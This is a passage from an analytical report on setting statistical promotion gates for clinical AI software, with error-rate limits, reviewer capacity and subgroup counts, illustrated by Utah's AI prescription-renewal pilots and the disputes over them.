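If the software proposes the forbidden drug and a doctor catches it, the proposal still counts as a breach of the hard stop, because after the promotion no doctor will check until the next day.

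Operational outcomes need their own condition because a tool can pass every earlier test and then fail in use. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes software for diabetic eye disease that matched specialists on old images. In Thai clinics, it rejected images because of poor lighting and timed out on slow internet connections. *Accelerating health system innovation* (Sandhu, Sendak and colleagues, 2023) reports that intensive care leaders at Duke University's hospitals asked for a tool to identify heart attack patients who didn't need intensive care. Emergency doctors had to type in the data themselves, though the benefit went to intensive care, and they mostly ignored the tool.

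Reviewer capacity is partly arithmetic. If the software proposes 120 renewals a day and a proper review takes four minutes, the clinic needs eight hours of a doctor's time. If only five hours are available, each review gets two and a half minutes, and the doctor will probably catch fewer errors. The clinic also needs capacity after a promotion, because it still has to review renewals the next day and handle the cases the software escalates.

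Staff need to rehearse switching the program off. Stopping it takes seconds, but someone must then find and complete the unfinished renewals. A clinic may be unable to do this if it has reassigned the people who used to handle renewals.

Passing one of these conditions should not make up for failing another. If the clinic averaged them into one score, a large saving of time could offset a high miss rate. The RISED tests from Bellibatlu and colleagues show how uneven a model's results can be. On the American diabetes records, their model was almost unaffected when they encoded the same patient's data differently, but it failed decisively on consistency between patient groups and on stability when the threshold changed. An average could have hidden both failures. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of software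 that identifies structures during keyhole gallbladder surgery, also treats technical, workflow and patient results as complementary but not interchangeable. Surgeons don't necessarily injure fewer bile ducts when the software recognises anatomy better.

Requiring a tool to pass every condition can block good tools. A good tool with a 90% chance of passing each of seven independent conditions has only a 48% chance of passing them all. The hospital can reduce this problem by collecting enough cases for each condition, but it shouldn't let the tool fail one. When every condition is required, a dangerous tool's chance of promotion is at most its chance of passing the condition it ought to fail. If that chance is 5%, the tool's chance of promotion can't exceed 5%, however many conditions are added.

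Bellibatlu and colleagues also allow a third verdict besides pass and fail, "inconclusive", which their tests returned on a survey of 4,096 people. A promotion gate needs the same option, because a tool with too few cases has neither passed nor failed. The tool should stay at its present stage while the hospital collects more cases.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose the renewal software has handled 250 cases without a severe error. If its true severe error rate is p, the chance of n cases without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 250 cases, the limit is about 1.2%. The same rule gives the 3% limit for the chatbot AMIE after 100 supervised conversations.

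| Cases | 95% upper limit with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

After 250 renewals without a severe error, the true rate could still be about one in 83. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the clinic needs about 3,000 renewals without a severe error, which takes 60 working days at 50 renewals a day. A safe tool can also fail this test by chance. One that makes a severe error in 1 of every 2,000 renewals, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing.

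The rule assumes someone would have noticed every failure. If reviewers catch half of the severe errors, 1,000 cases with none recorded give an upper limit of 0.6%, twice the figure in the table. The rule also assumes the cases are independent and typical of future cases. Ten renewals for one patient with stable blood pressure are much weaker evidence than ten renewals for different patients.

### The chance of passing

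Suppose the clinic's gate requires a concordance rate (agreement with reviewers) above 98% over 250 cases. Five disagreements would put the rate at exactly 98%, so the software passes with four or fewer. The binomial distribution gives its chance of passing.

| True rate of recorded disagreement | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 4% | 3% |
| 2% | 44% |
| 1% | 89% |

The gate usually stops software with a 4% disagreement rate and usually passes software with a 1% rate. Between those rates, the result depends largely on luck. Changing the rule's wording to "at least 98%" would allow five disagreements and raise the chance of passing software with a 2% disagreement rate from 44% to 62%.

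But the gate counts only the disagreements that reviewers record, so poor checking makes software more likely to pass. The recorded disagreement rate is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors reviewers catch. Software that is wrong in 4% of cases has a 3% chance of passing if reviewers catch every error. If they catch half, recorded disagreement falls to 2% and the chance of passing rises to 44%. If they catch a quarter, the chance rises to 89%, about 30 times what it would be if they caught every error.

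A stricter rule would require the 95% upper limit on disagreement to be below 2%. Over 250 cases, this allows one disagreement. Software with a true disagreement rate of 2% would then have about a 4% chance of passing, but software with a true rate of 1% would have only a 29% chance. Over 1,000 cases, the same rule allows 12 disagreements, and the chance of passing rises to 79% for software with a 1% rate but stays at about 4% for software with a 2% rate. A larger sample therefore lets the clinic reject most bad tools without also rejecting most good ones. It doesn't correct for poor reviewing, so the gate also needs planted errors and audits.

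### Choosing what to compare the tool with

Doctors, too, may be unable to meet an absolute limit on errors. A non-inferiority test instead requires evidence that the tool is not worse than a comparator by more than a set margin. In the MASAI trial, for example, researchers had to rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers.

Suppose current care makes severe errors in 1% of cases and the clinic sets a margin of 0.5 percentage points. The tool passes if the 95% confidence interval for the difference in error rates (tool minus current care) stays below 0.5 points. For an equally safe tool to have an 80% chance of passing, each group needs roughly 15.7 × p(1 − p)/Δ² patients, where p is the error rate and Δ is the margin. In this example, each group needs about 6,200 patients. Halving the margin raises the number to about 25,000.

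A margin that sounds small can allow a lot of harm. If the severe error rate is 1%, a margin of half a percentage point lets it rise by half. The clinic should therefore justify the margin by what patients gain from the promotion. Getting a blood pressure tablet a day sooner would justify only a very small margin, while treating people who otherwise couldn't see a doctor for months might justify a larger one.

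Margins can also accumulate. If each new version is allowed to be 0.5 points worse than the one before, four replacements in a row could each pass and leave the model 2 points worse than the original. *AEGIS*, a system for approving updates to medical AI, guards against this by comparing every version with a fixed reference as well as a minimum standard. In its sepsis test, one update met the minimum but fell below the reference, so the system sent it for clinical review.

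The choice of comparator can decide the result. Suppose severe errors occur at these rates per 1,000 renewals:

- 10 when one doctor works alone.
- 6 in usual care, where a pharmacist also checks the prescription.
- 5 when the software works alone.
- 4 when a doctor reviews the software's proposals in advance.

Ending the advance review would raise severe errors from 4 to 5, even though the software outperforms both the lone doctor and usual care. Usual care is the right comparator when the clinic first adopts the software, but the right comparator for a promotion is the arrangement it would replace. According to Sandhu and colleagues, Duke's innovation institute sets its targets against standard practice before it develops a model. That approach suits decisions about adoption better than decisions about promotion.

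A panel of experts is better used to judge answers from both the software and clinicians than to set the standard the software must match, provided that the panel doesn't know which answers came from which. No clinic meets a panel's standard, because patients don't ordinarily get care from three specialists with unlimited time. Comparing the software with a single clinician is the weakest choice, since one doctor may be unusually good or bad.

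### Looking at the results more than once

A clinic whose software fails the gate will probably try again. Suppose it checks each new batch of 250 cases and promotes the software as soon as one batch passes. Software with 4% recorded disagreement has a 3% chance of passing on each batch but a 24% chance of passing at least once in ten. If reviewers catch only half of its errors, the chance of passing at least once is 82% after three batches. Checking the latest 250 cases every day would give the software even more opportunities to pass.

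The simplest remedy is to count all cases so far instead of only the latest batch, so that a bad month stays in the record. The clinic should also fix the number of looks beforehand and demand stronger evidence at each. With five planned looks, it could accept a 1% risk of a wrong pass at each one, which keeps the total risk to 5% at most. The upper limit on the failure rate after n cases without a failure is then 4.6/n, or 0.46% after 1,000 cases.

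Updating the software complicates the case count. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* describes adaptive trials, in which researchers examine interim results, update the algorithm and validate it again. Cases from before the update can show where the old version failed, but they can't simply be added to the new version's total. If developers are allowed to discard every failed batch by releasing an update, they can keep trying until a batch passes by luck.

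### Pooled counts

A total can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose the renewal software has handled 1,000 cases with no severe errors.

| Drug type | Renewals | Disagreements | Agreement | 95% upper limit on severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure drugs | 900 | 9 | 99% | 0.3% |
| Diabetes drugs | 80 | 1 | 98.8% | 3.7% |
| Blood thinners | 20 | 5 | 75% | 14% |
| All | 1,000 | 15 | 98.5% | 0.3% |

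The software passes a 98% gate overall, almost entirely because of its record with blood pressure drugs. Doctors disagreed with a quarter of its blood thinner renewals, and its severe error rate on those renewals could be as high as 14%. A clinic that promoted it for all three types would give it authority over drugs it has rarely handled.

The clinic should therefore count each type separately and promote the software only for types that pass. This extends the principle that Kazemzadeh and Naderi apply to a product's functions. Zhou's *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (2026) applies the same principle to kinds of failure. It tests for factual errors, privacy leaks, bias and three other risks separately, because a language model can do well on one and badly on another.

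Counting each of twenty drug types separately, at 250 cases each, takes 5,000 cases, and the rare types may take years. Separate counts also make it more likely that some type passes by luck. If the software has a 4% disagreement rate for all twenty types, there is a 42% chance that at least one passes. The clinic could group drugs that share the same hazards, so that all drugs needing kidney tests count together. Statisticians can also estimate each type's rate partly from the others, which helps when the types are alike. But that method would treat good results for blood pressure tablets as partial evidence that the software is safe for blood thinners, so a hazardous type should have its own evidence.

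The same problem arises with patient groups, and a developer's claim to have corrected a bias doesn't solve it. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies from before December 2022. Most reported that their method reduced bias, but none had tested it in live care.

### What published schemes require

Duke has two relevant processes. Sandhu and colleagues describe the first, a stage-gate process for models that Duke's innovation institute develops. A committee called ABCDS (Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support) Oversight runs the second, reviewing models meant for patient care throughout Duke Health. The committee was managing 52 models when Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues described it in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (2022). Gadhoumi and colleagues set out the four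 phases of the ABCDS process, and Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), a draft for its fast-track review, lists the evidence a team might submit.

*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that would check every use of an AI function against its registered limits and block any use outside them. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) proposes letting models keep learning in use under continuous monitoring.

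| Scheme | Before silent operation | Before clinicians use it | Before or during wider use | Pass marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke stage-gate process | Targets set against standard practice; tests of errors, workload and cost on old records | Silent results compared with outcomes; clinical leaders check thresholds | Monitoring and feedback from users | None given |
| ABCDS Oversight | Validation on old records | Prospective results, a small chart review, a risk assessment and a monitoring plan | Trial with some users, compared with the existing standard | None given |
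| Clinical Harness | Validation of each function, with its limits and fallback | Logs of blocked inputs, escalations and disagreements with clinicians | Prospective study of care, safety, overrides and workload | Set in advance by those responsible |
| Dynamic deployment | Initial training and testing | No fixed gate | Continuous monitoring of outcomes, workflow and expert reviews | None given |

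Duke's stage-gate process handles reviewer capacity well because it measures alerts per shift and the time needed to evaluate each one. It also weights errors by severity, in a sense, by assigning a cost to each false positive and false negative. An external board oversaw the safety and effectiveness of Sepsis Watch, the institute's sepsis tool. After the tool launched, the share of cases that met a national standard for sepsis treatment rose from 31% to 64%. This before-and-after result is preliminary and can't separate the software's effect from that of the new nursing role introduced with it.

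The ABCDS checkpoint explicitly covers the impact of false negatives and the criteria for retiring the tool, which many plans leave until something goes wrong. But its list is labelled "potential supportive evidence" and sets no minimum, so the committee has to judge how much evidence is enough. A committee can consider circumstances that a formula would not cover, but it can also approve a popular project on evidence it would have rejected from another team. Duke has tried to reduce this risk with a guide that standardises its criteria, described in *Translating ethical and quality principles for the effective, safe and fair development*.

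The Clinical Harness proposal by Xu and colleagues has the structure closest to a complete gate. It requires each transition to have acceptance criteria set in advance, named clinical and technical owners, a way to roll back, and a record of unresolved risks. Success in silent operation does not by itself justify live use. Combined functions need their own validation, because two functions that work well separately can be unsafe together, for example if they assume different patient populations. The proposal's example, nine functions for osteoporosis care, is a design and not a working system, and it leaves the hard numerical choices to whoever adopts it.

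Other schemes borrow the phases of drug trials. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) proposed phased research with suitable study designs for each stage, and a framework published in *npj Digital Medicine* in February 2025 is also modelled on clinical trials. Phases help match studies to the claims they can support. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of deployment research, warns that people cite studies of very different designs as if they supported the same conclusions.

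Rosenthal and colleagues object that all such sequences assume a frozen model, whereas a language model's behaviour can change with its instructions, users and updates. They cite precedents in early drug trials, where researchers adjust doses as results arrive. The objection is a good reason to keep measuring after promotion, but continuous learning makes rare errors very hard to count. If a model changes every week, the 3,000 cases needed for an error rate limit of 1 in 1,000 will cover many versions. Rosenthal and colleagues accept that the risks of continual learning may outweigh its benefits for surgical robots and for systems that act without human oversight, which most need a gate.

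RISED and AEGIS use numerical thresholds. RISED gives default pass marks and tests them with confidence intervals, but it covers only the period before live use, so it can't test operational outcomes or reviewers. AEGIS sorts updates into approval, conditional approval, clinical review and rejection. *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* bases a tool's authority in each case on the tool's confidence and transparency, and describes its own threshold values as illustrative. Numbers make a decision easier to check, but a particular clinic can't work out from any of these schemes how many severe errors it should tolerate.

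### How strict to be

Critics of strict gates argue that waiting also harms patients. Rosenthal and colleagues cite reviews that found only 86 randomised trials of machine learning in medicine worldwide by 2024, up from 41 in 2022, and say that most advances never reach patients. In a survey of 1,000 British doctors, 20% already used generative AI in their practice, presumably without formal validation. If a hospital takes two years to approve a tool, its doctors may use an unapproved one in the meantime.

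The same literature also supports strictness. Rosenthal and colleagues cite a finding that more than 40% of 521 AI devices authorised by the FDA lacked clinical validation data. A tool that enters care without a proper test is in effect tested on its first patients, usually without their knowledge and without anyone recording the results. The small number of trials doesn't measure how much benefit patients have lost, because many of the untested models may not work.

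The dispute over testing tools before live use depends on how many of them help and how many harm. Suppose 100 tools are waiting for their first live use. Eighty would each prevent 12 deaths a year, 15 would make no difference and 5 would each cause 20 deaths a year. Over three years, using them all immediately would prevent a net 2,580 deaths. Testing them for six months first and keeping only the good ones would prevent 2,400, so the delay would lead to 180 more deaths. Now suppose only 40 are helpful, 20 are harmful and the rest make no difference. Over the same period, immediate use would prevent a net 240 deaths and testing first would prevent 1,200.

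The calculation assumes that the tests always give the right answer and that nobody would notice the harmful tools during three years of use. Better monitoring would strengthen the case for moving faster. Still, the silent trials at Duke and in Toronto found serious faults in models that had looked good on old records, so a hospital has little reason to assume that almost every tool is helpful.

The harm of delay is also a weaker argument for promoting the software than for first using it. A patient whose doctor reviews the software's proposals already gets most of the benefit. Keeping the review for another six months takes up the doctor's time and perhaps makes the patient wait an extra day. Delay does more harm where doctors are so scarce that reviewing every output limits how many people get care, and a clinic there could reasonably accept more uncertainty.

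Figures from hospital committees suggest that they approve most of the models they review but refuse some. UC Davis Health's *Analytics Oversight Committee (AOC)* reports that the committee had approved 14 of the 20 models it had evaluated since March 2021, some on condition that a pilot succeeded. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* reports ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy at UW Health. High approval rates could mean that weak projects drop out before review or that the gate is easy to pass. Readers could tell which only if committees published their criteria and results.

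### Sharing evidence and scaling the gate

A small hospital can't collect thousands of cases for every tool. But if twelve hospitals run the same version at the same threshold and contribute 250 cases each, their combined 3,000 cases are enough to check for severe errors at the level of 1 in 1,000. They don't need to share patient records. Sandhu and colleagues describe how, when Jefferson Health tested Duke's sepsis model, Duke sent the software to be run locally and the patient data stayed where they were.

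Pooled evidence can't replace local checks, because if the data link at one hospital is faulty, its 250 cases will barely affect the pooled result. A local check can find a gross fault in a few cases. If a fault makes the software wrong in 20% of a hospital's cases, checking 14 gives a 96% chance of seeing at least one error. Hospitals could therefore pool their evidence on rare severe errors, while each one tests its own data link, alert threshold, workload and off switch.

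American laboratories divide the work in a similar way. A laboratory that adopts an authorised test verifies the maker's performance figures on its own equipment without repeating the whole validation. Herman, Reece and Weissman (2024), in *Lessons for local oversight of AI in medicine*, propose overseeing decision-support AI in the same way, with roles for both federal bodies and hospitals. *Addressing the “elephant in the room” of AI clinical decision support* raises the concern that regulators couldn't examine every locally adapted tool without creating bottlenecks. It suggests treating partnerships between hospitals and software suppliers differently from manufacturers that sell one device to many customers, and regulating the partnerships at the level of the organisation.

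A hospital that struggles to carry out even local checks needs a minimum set it can sustain. For software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis, *Beyond overall accuracy* proposes logging versions, monitoring how many people the software refers, periodically verifying a random sample, and setting escalation triggers in advance. These checks can catch many failures but give weak evidence about rare ones, so a hospital that can do no more should keep the tool's authority narrow.

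The gate should also be stricter when harm is harder to undo. The gallbladder surgery review recommends stronger evidence the closer an output comes to an irreversible surgical action. If serious bile duct injuries occurred in 3 of every 1,000 operations, a trial would need about 16,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate, far more than one hospital can enrol. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* similarly recommends stronger safety measures, withdrawal criteria and fallback plans where the stakes are high and the tool plays a large part in the decision.

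For the renewal software, the clinic might accept next-day review of a moisturising cream after a few hundred good cases, because a mistake would probably do little damage in a day. It might require several thousand for blood pressure drugs and keep advance review for blood thinners indefinitely. The classification has to reflect the consequences of a missed case as well as those of the action itself. A scan moved down a radiologist's list can easily be moved back up, but if it shows a bleed, the patient may already have waited hours.

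## A worked case: AI prescribing in Utah

Utah is testing stages like these on real patients. Software from the company Doctronic began handling requests to renew prescriptions there in December 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, and the state has since approved three more prescribing pilots. In all four, doctors at first approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. If the software meets certain conditions, it may then send prescriptions itself, and doctors check all of them afterwards at first and only a sample later.

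### How Utah suspends its rules

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) allows an exception called a regulatory mitigation agreement, which permits one company to use AI in a way that a law or rule would otherwise prohibit. The company signs the agreement with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the regulator in charge of the rule, which for prescribing is the Division of Professional Licensing. An agreement can last 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, by 12 months each time. The office must audit the company regularly and can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

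Doctronic's contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. All three parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The Division agrees not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice or for breaking certain telehealth rules, as long as the software only renews prescriptions and the company follows the agreed procedures. It also agrees not to discipline doctors merely because their names appear on renewals the software issued. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), agreements like this suspend only the state's own enforcement. They don't change the standard of care or protect the company from lawsuits.

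Doctronic's terms of service initially conflicted with that. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, found that they included a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* now lists a ban on such broad disclaimers and a requirement that companies carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves.

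### What each pilot may do

Doctronic's software can renew a prescription that a clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug or change a dose. It works from a fixed list of about 190 common drugs, which excludes controlled substances and injections. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label, and the software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a service that holds prescription records. It then asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and recent blood tests, and either recommends the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

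Legion Health's software renews prescriptions only for maintenance psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants. A summary from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists benzodiazepines and antipsychotics among the exclusions. The software must hand the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person. August AI's pilot covers renewals of maintenance drugs for adults in stable health.

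Nolla Health's app goes further and issues first prescriptions, though only for acne. It scores the acne from photographs of the face taken from five angles and chooses from eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). It is not allowed to prescribe pills. Hard stops exclude patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

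The office's FAQ explains the principle behind these limits. The state is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer could do more harm or when the harm would be harder to undo. Nolla's pilot fits this principle well, since the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Doctronic's pilot fits it less well because its list includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, blood thinners that can cause fatal bleeding.

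### The stages and pass marks

| Pilot | Doctors approve before issue | Doctors check all afterwards | Doctors check a sample | Conditions for moving up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 patients originally; now 250 filled prescriptions in each medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | Benchmarks without figures in the original agreement |
| Legion | 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98% agreement in the first stage, over 99% in the second |
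| August AI | 250 renewals | Next 1,000 renewals | At least 5% in each medication class | Performance benchmarks |
| Nolla | 100 patients, with two doctors approving each prescription | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | At least 95% concordance and no missed hard stops |

The figures for August AI come from the Hindustan Times article *Utah tests AI prescribing, should India pay attention?* Moving up a stage requires the state's approval as well as the set number of cases.

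Doctronic's original agreement names three benchmarks for its first stage: the share of eligible requests the software approves, how closely its decisions match doctors', and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy's system. The agreement attaches no figures to these benchmarks, so the office could decide what counted as good enough after seeing the results. The software could also score higher on the first benchmark by approving requests that should have gone to a doctor.

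Legion's pass marks are strict, but every disagreement counts equally, whether it concerns the length of a renewal or a patient who has become manic. The stricter test also comes late. Software with a true disagreement rate of 2% would have a 44% chance of passing a test like Legion's first, and less than a 1% chance of passing the second. If it passed the first, though, it would have sent up to 1,000 prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval by the time of the second.

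Of these gates, Nolla's ban on missed hard stops comes closest to a separate limit on serious errors. But it tests the software only on patients who should trigger a hard stop, and there may be few of them. If ten of the first 100 patients should trigger one and the software catches all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. The 95% concordance requirement is less demanding. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that, according to Nolla, clinicians had already agreed with over 96% of the system's recommendations, so the system could pass with slightly lower agreement than the company claims it had before.

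### From 250 in total to 250 per group

The office has since changed Doctronic's first gate. Originally, the software could move up after 250 cases in total, even if most were for blood pressure drugs and statins. Now each medication group moves up separately, after pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group. Becker's Hospital Review had already reported a separate threshold for each group in January, although the signed agreement set a single threshold of 250 patients overall.

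The drugs on the original list fall into at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular, metabolic and mental health. If the new groups follow these classes, Doctronic needs at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions before all of its drugs can move to the next stage. Reviewing each group separately prevents the software from gaining authority over antidepressants because of its record with blood pressure tablets.

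The groups may still be too broad, because the list sorts drugs mainly by use rather than by how dangerous a wrong renewal would be. Apixaban and rivaroxaban are in the same class as aspirin, which many people take daily to prevent heart attacks. Suppose the first 250 prescriptions in this class include 200 for aspirin and 50 for the two stronger drugs. Even if none of the 50 involves a severe error, the true rate of severe errors for those drugs could be about 6%. Counting the stronger drugs separately would fix this, though the count would take longer to complete.

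The new rule also counts prescriptions, whereas the agreement counted patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says many people return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. The 250 prescriptions in a group could therefore come from far fewer than 250 patients, which would make them weaker evidence.

### Evidence from a different task

Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 remote urgent-care visits. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Experts reviewed the cases where the two diagnoses differed and judged the software better in 36.1% of them. Doctronic's two founders are among the study's authors.

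The software's performance in urgent care is poor evidence of how often it would miss a problem when renewing a prescription. An urgent care patient with a sore throat describes a new complaint, and the clinician chooses a treatment. A patient renewing a blood pressure drug may feel well while their kidneys are failing, so the software has to find out whether anything has changed since the last prescription. The office makes a similar distinction in its memorandum, noting that long-term records matter most in managing chronic disease.

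The 99.2% figure could justify letting the software into a pilot with full review, but not lightening that review. The state rightly asked for new results from renewals.

### The first five months

The state published Doctronic's first results in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. The first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. A second physician reviewed that 9%. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate. Physicians agreed with 69% of the escalations and judged the other 31% overly cautious.

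The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests. It treats an overly cautious escalation as one where the physician would have renewed the drug.

| | Software recommended renewal | Software escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician would renew | 655 | 87 | 742 |
| Physician wanted more information | 65 | 193 | 258 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

The first physicians judged that 258 requests needed more information. The software escalated 193 of these (75%) and recommended renewal for the other 65. The 91% agreement rate does not reflect these misses well because most requests were straightforward. If a recommended renewal counts as a miss only when both physicians wanted more information, about 22 misses remain and the share escalated rises to 90%.

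A miss in this sense is not necessarily dangerous, since a doctor may ask for a recent blood test that turns out to be normal. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that Doctronic had used a published scale to rate the risk of each disagreement. All the ratings fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", but the company was grading its own software's errors.

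Doctronic's physicians also did the reviews, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent evaluation, which could test the ratings and the agreement rates.

### Choosing between 91% and 97%

TechTarget reported the 91% figure. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gave the 97% figure and called the results very reasonable. Both figures are correct, but they could lead to different decisions.

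The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned. The second physician sided with the software in about 6 of every 9 of these. If second physicians had also read the renewals that the first accepted, and had been equally demanding, they would have questioned some of those too, amounting to about 6% of all recommended renewals. Both physicians would then have accepted only about 85% of the recommended renewals.

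The table compares the results of the three ways of counting with the pass marks from the other pilots, which Doctronic does not have to meet.

| How agreement is counted | Agreement | Nolla's mark (at least 95%) | Legion's first mark (over 98%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one physician accepts | 97% | Pass | Fail |
| First physician accepts | 91% | Fail | Fail |
| Both physicians accept (estimate) | 85% | Fail | Fail |

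A gate therefore has to define agreement before anyone sees the results. This matters for Nolla too, since two doctors review each of its early prescriptions and may disagree with each other.

The office has a reasonable argument against relying on the 91% alone. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, the office's slides for the Medical Licensing Board, reports that clinicians agreed with the software as often as with one another. On the assumptions above, two physicians would agree on about 88% of the recommended renewals, so a human doctor might also fail a 98% gate. But an agreement rate can't separate matters of taste from real errors, so an independent expert would still have to judge the disputed cases.

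Utah reports overly cautious escalations separately from the software's other disagreements with the first physician, which is better than combining them. If the gate counted all outputs, the 87 overly cautious escalations would count against the software, and its agreement with the first physician would fall to 85%. Doctronic could then improve its score by escalating less. Adam Oskowitz, the other co-founder, says the company can "tune the system" to approve more, and some of the additional approvals might be wrong. The state isn't pressing for more approvals. Its data sheet, as TechTarget quotes it, calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

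### Problems the reviewer can't see

The physicians judged each renewal using the information that the software had gathered. If the software didn't ask about something or the patient didn't mention it, the reviewer would probably approve the renewal, and the error would count as agreement. The 91% and 97% figures therefore don't account for these false negatives. They also depend on how carefully the reviewers read, and nobody has published a test of whether the reviewers catch planted errors.

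Surescripts records which drugs a patient has received, but it could lack other facts that a full medical record might contain. The office's memorandum lists falling kidney function, a low heart rate, a recent pregnancy and a hospital's decision to stop the drug. In one of its examples, another clinic has diagnosed bipolar disorder in a patient who takes an antidepressant. Such a patient needs a fresh assessment because antidepressants can set off mania, but a record of past prescriptions may not show the diagnosis.

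The office considered requiring patients to either share their full record or attend a free remote appointment before renewal. It decided this would exclude too many people, citing an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book the free appointment, and note the reason when they decline.

The memorandum also argues that ordinary renewals often rest on no better information than the software has. Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records, and a doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little individual review. This is a fair point about current practice, but the memorandum concedes that pharmacists and emergency doctors usually have something the software lacks, such as an in-person conversation or a physical examination.

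Another of the office's arguments is weaker. It says that the drug list already excludes the drugs for which recent clinical data matter most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposes extra conditions for several drugs still on the list:

- For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the software should ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting drugs and planned procedures, and escalate if any answer is yes. Patients should see a physician at about 90 days, and current laboratory results should be on file.
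- For long-term prednisone, a steroid, patients should see a physician at 60 days and every three months after that.
- For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, a basic blood test should be on file within 30 days of the first refill.

These precautions are sensible, but they confirm that missing data can matter for drugs in the pilot. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. Doctronic's list no longer includes flecainide or butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills.

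The record-sharing plan could help measure what reviewers miss. For patients who agree to share their records, a physician could first judge the renewal from the software's information and then open the full record. If the record changed the decision in 5 of 500 cases, the miss rate among those patients would be about 1%. Patients who share may differ from those who don't, so the result wouldn't cover everyone, but it would be much more informative than another agreement rate.

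After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the office. This is weaker evidence, because a patient who stays on an outdated dose may not fall ill for months and may never connect the illness with the renewal. Outside testers found that people could deliberately misuse the system, though the office thought the risk to typical users was limited.

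### The Medical Licensing Board's objections

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. The board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, said it had learned of the agreement only after the software was in use. It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor checks for side effects and new interactions and considers whether the drug still works. Without that check, a patient might stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

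The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the office replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that doctors were approving every renewal. They concluded that the pilot already met the standard of care. They also noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and they objected that the board had not made its recommendation in a public meeting.

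The reply answers the call for immediate suspension well, provided the reviewers are careful and have enough information. It is weaker on the board's concern about the later stages, when the software will send renewals before a doctor sees them. The state can then no longer cite prior approval as the safeguard and will need evidence about what the software itself misses.

The board has gained some influence since then. It has set up a working group that meets with the office to discuss proposals, and a physician it chose oversees the reviews in Nolla's pilot. The office's wider advisory group includes Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law who has criticised the Doctronic pilot in *JAMA Health Forum*. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

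### Federal law

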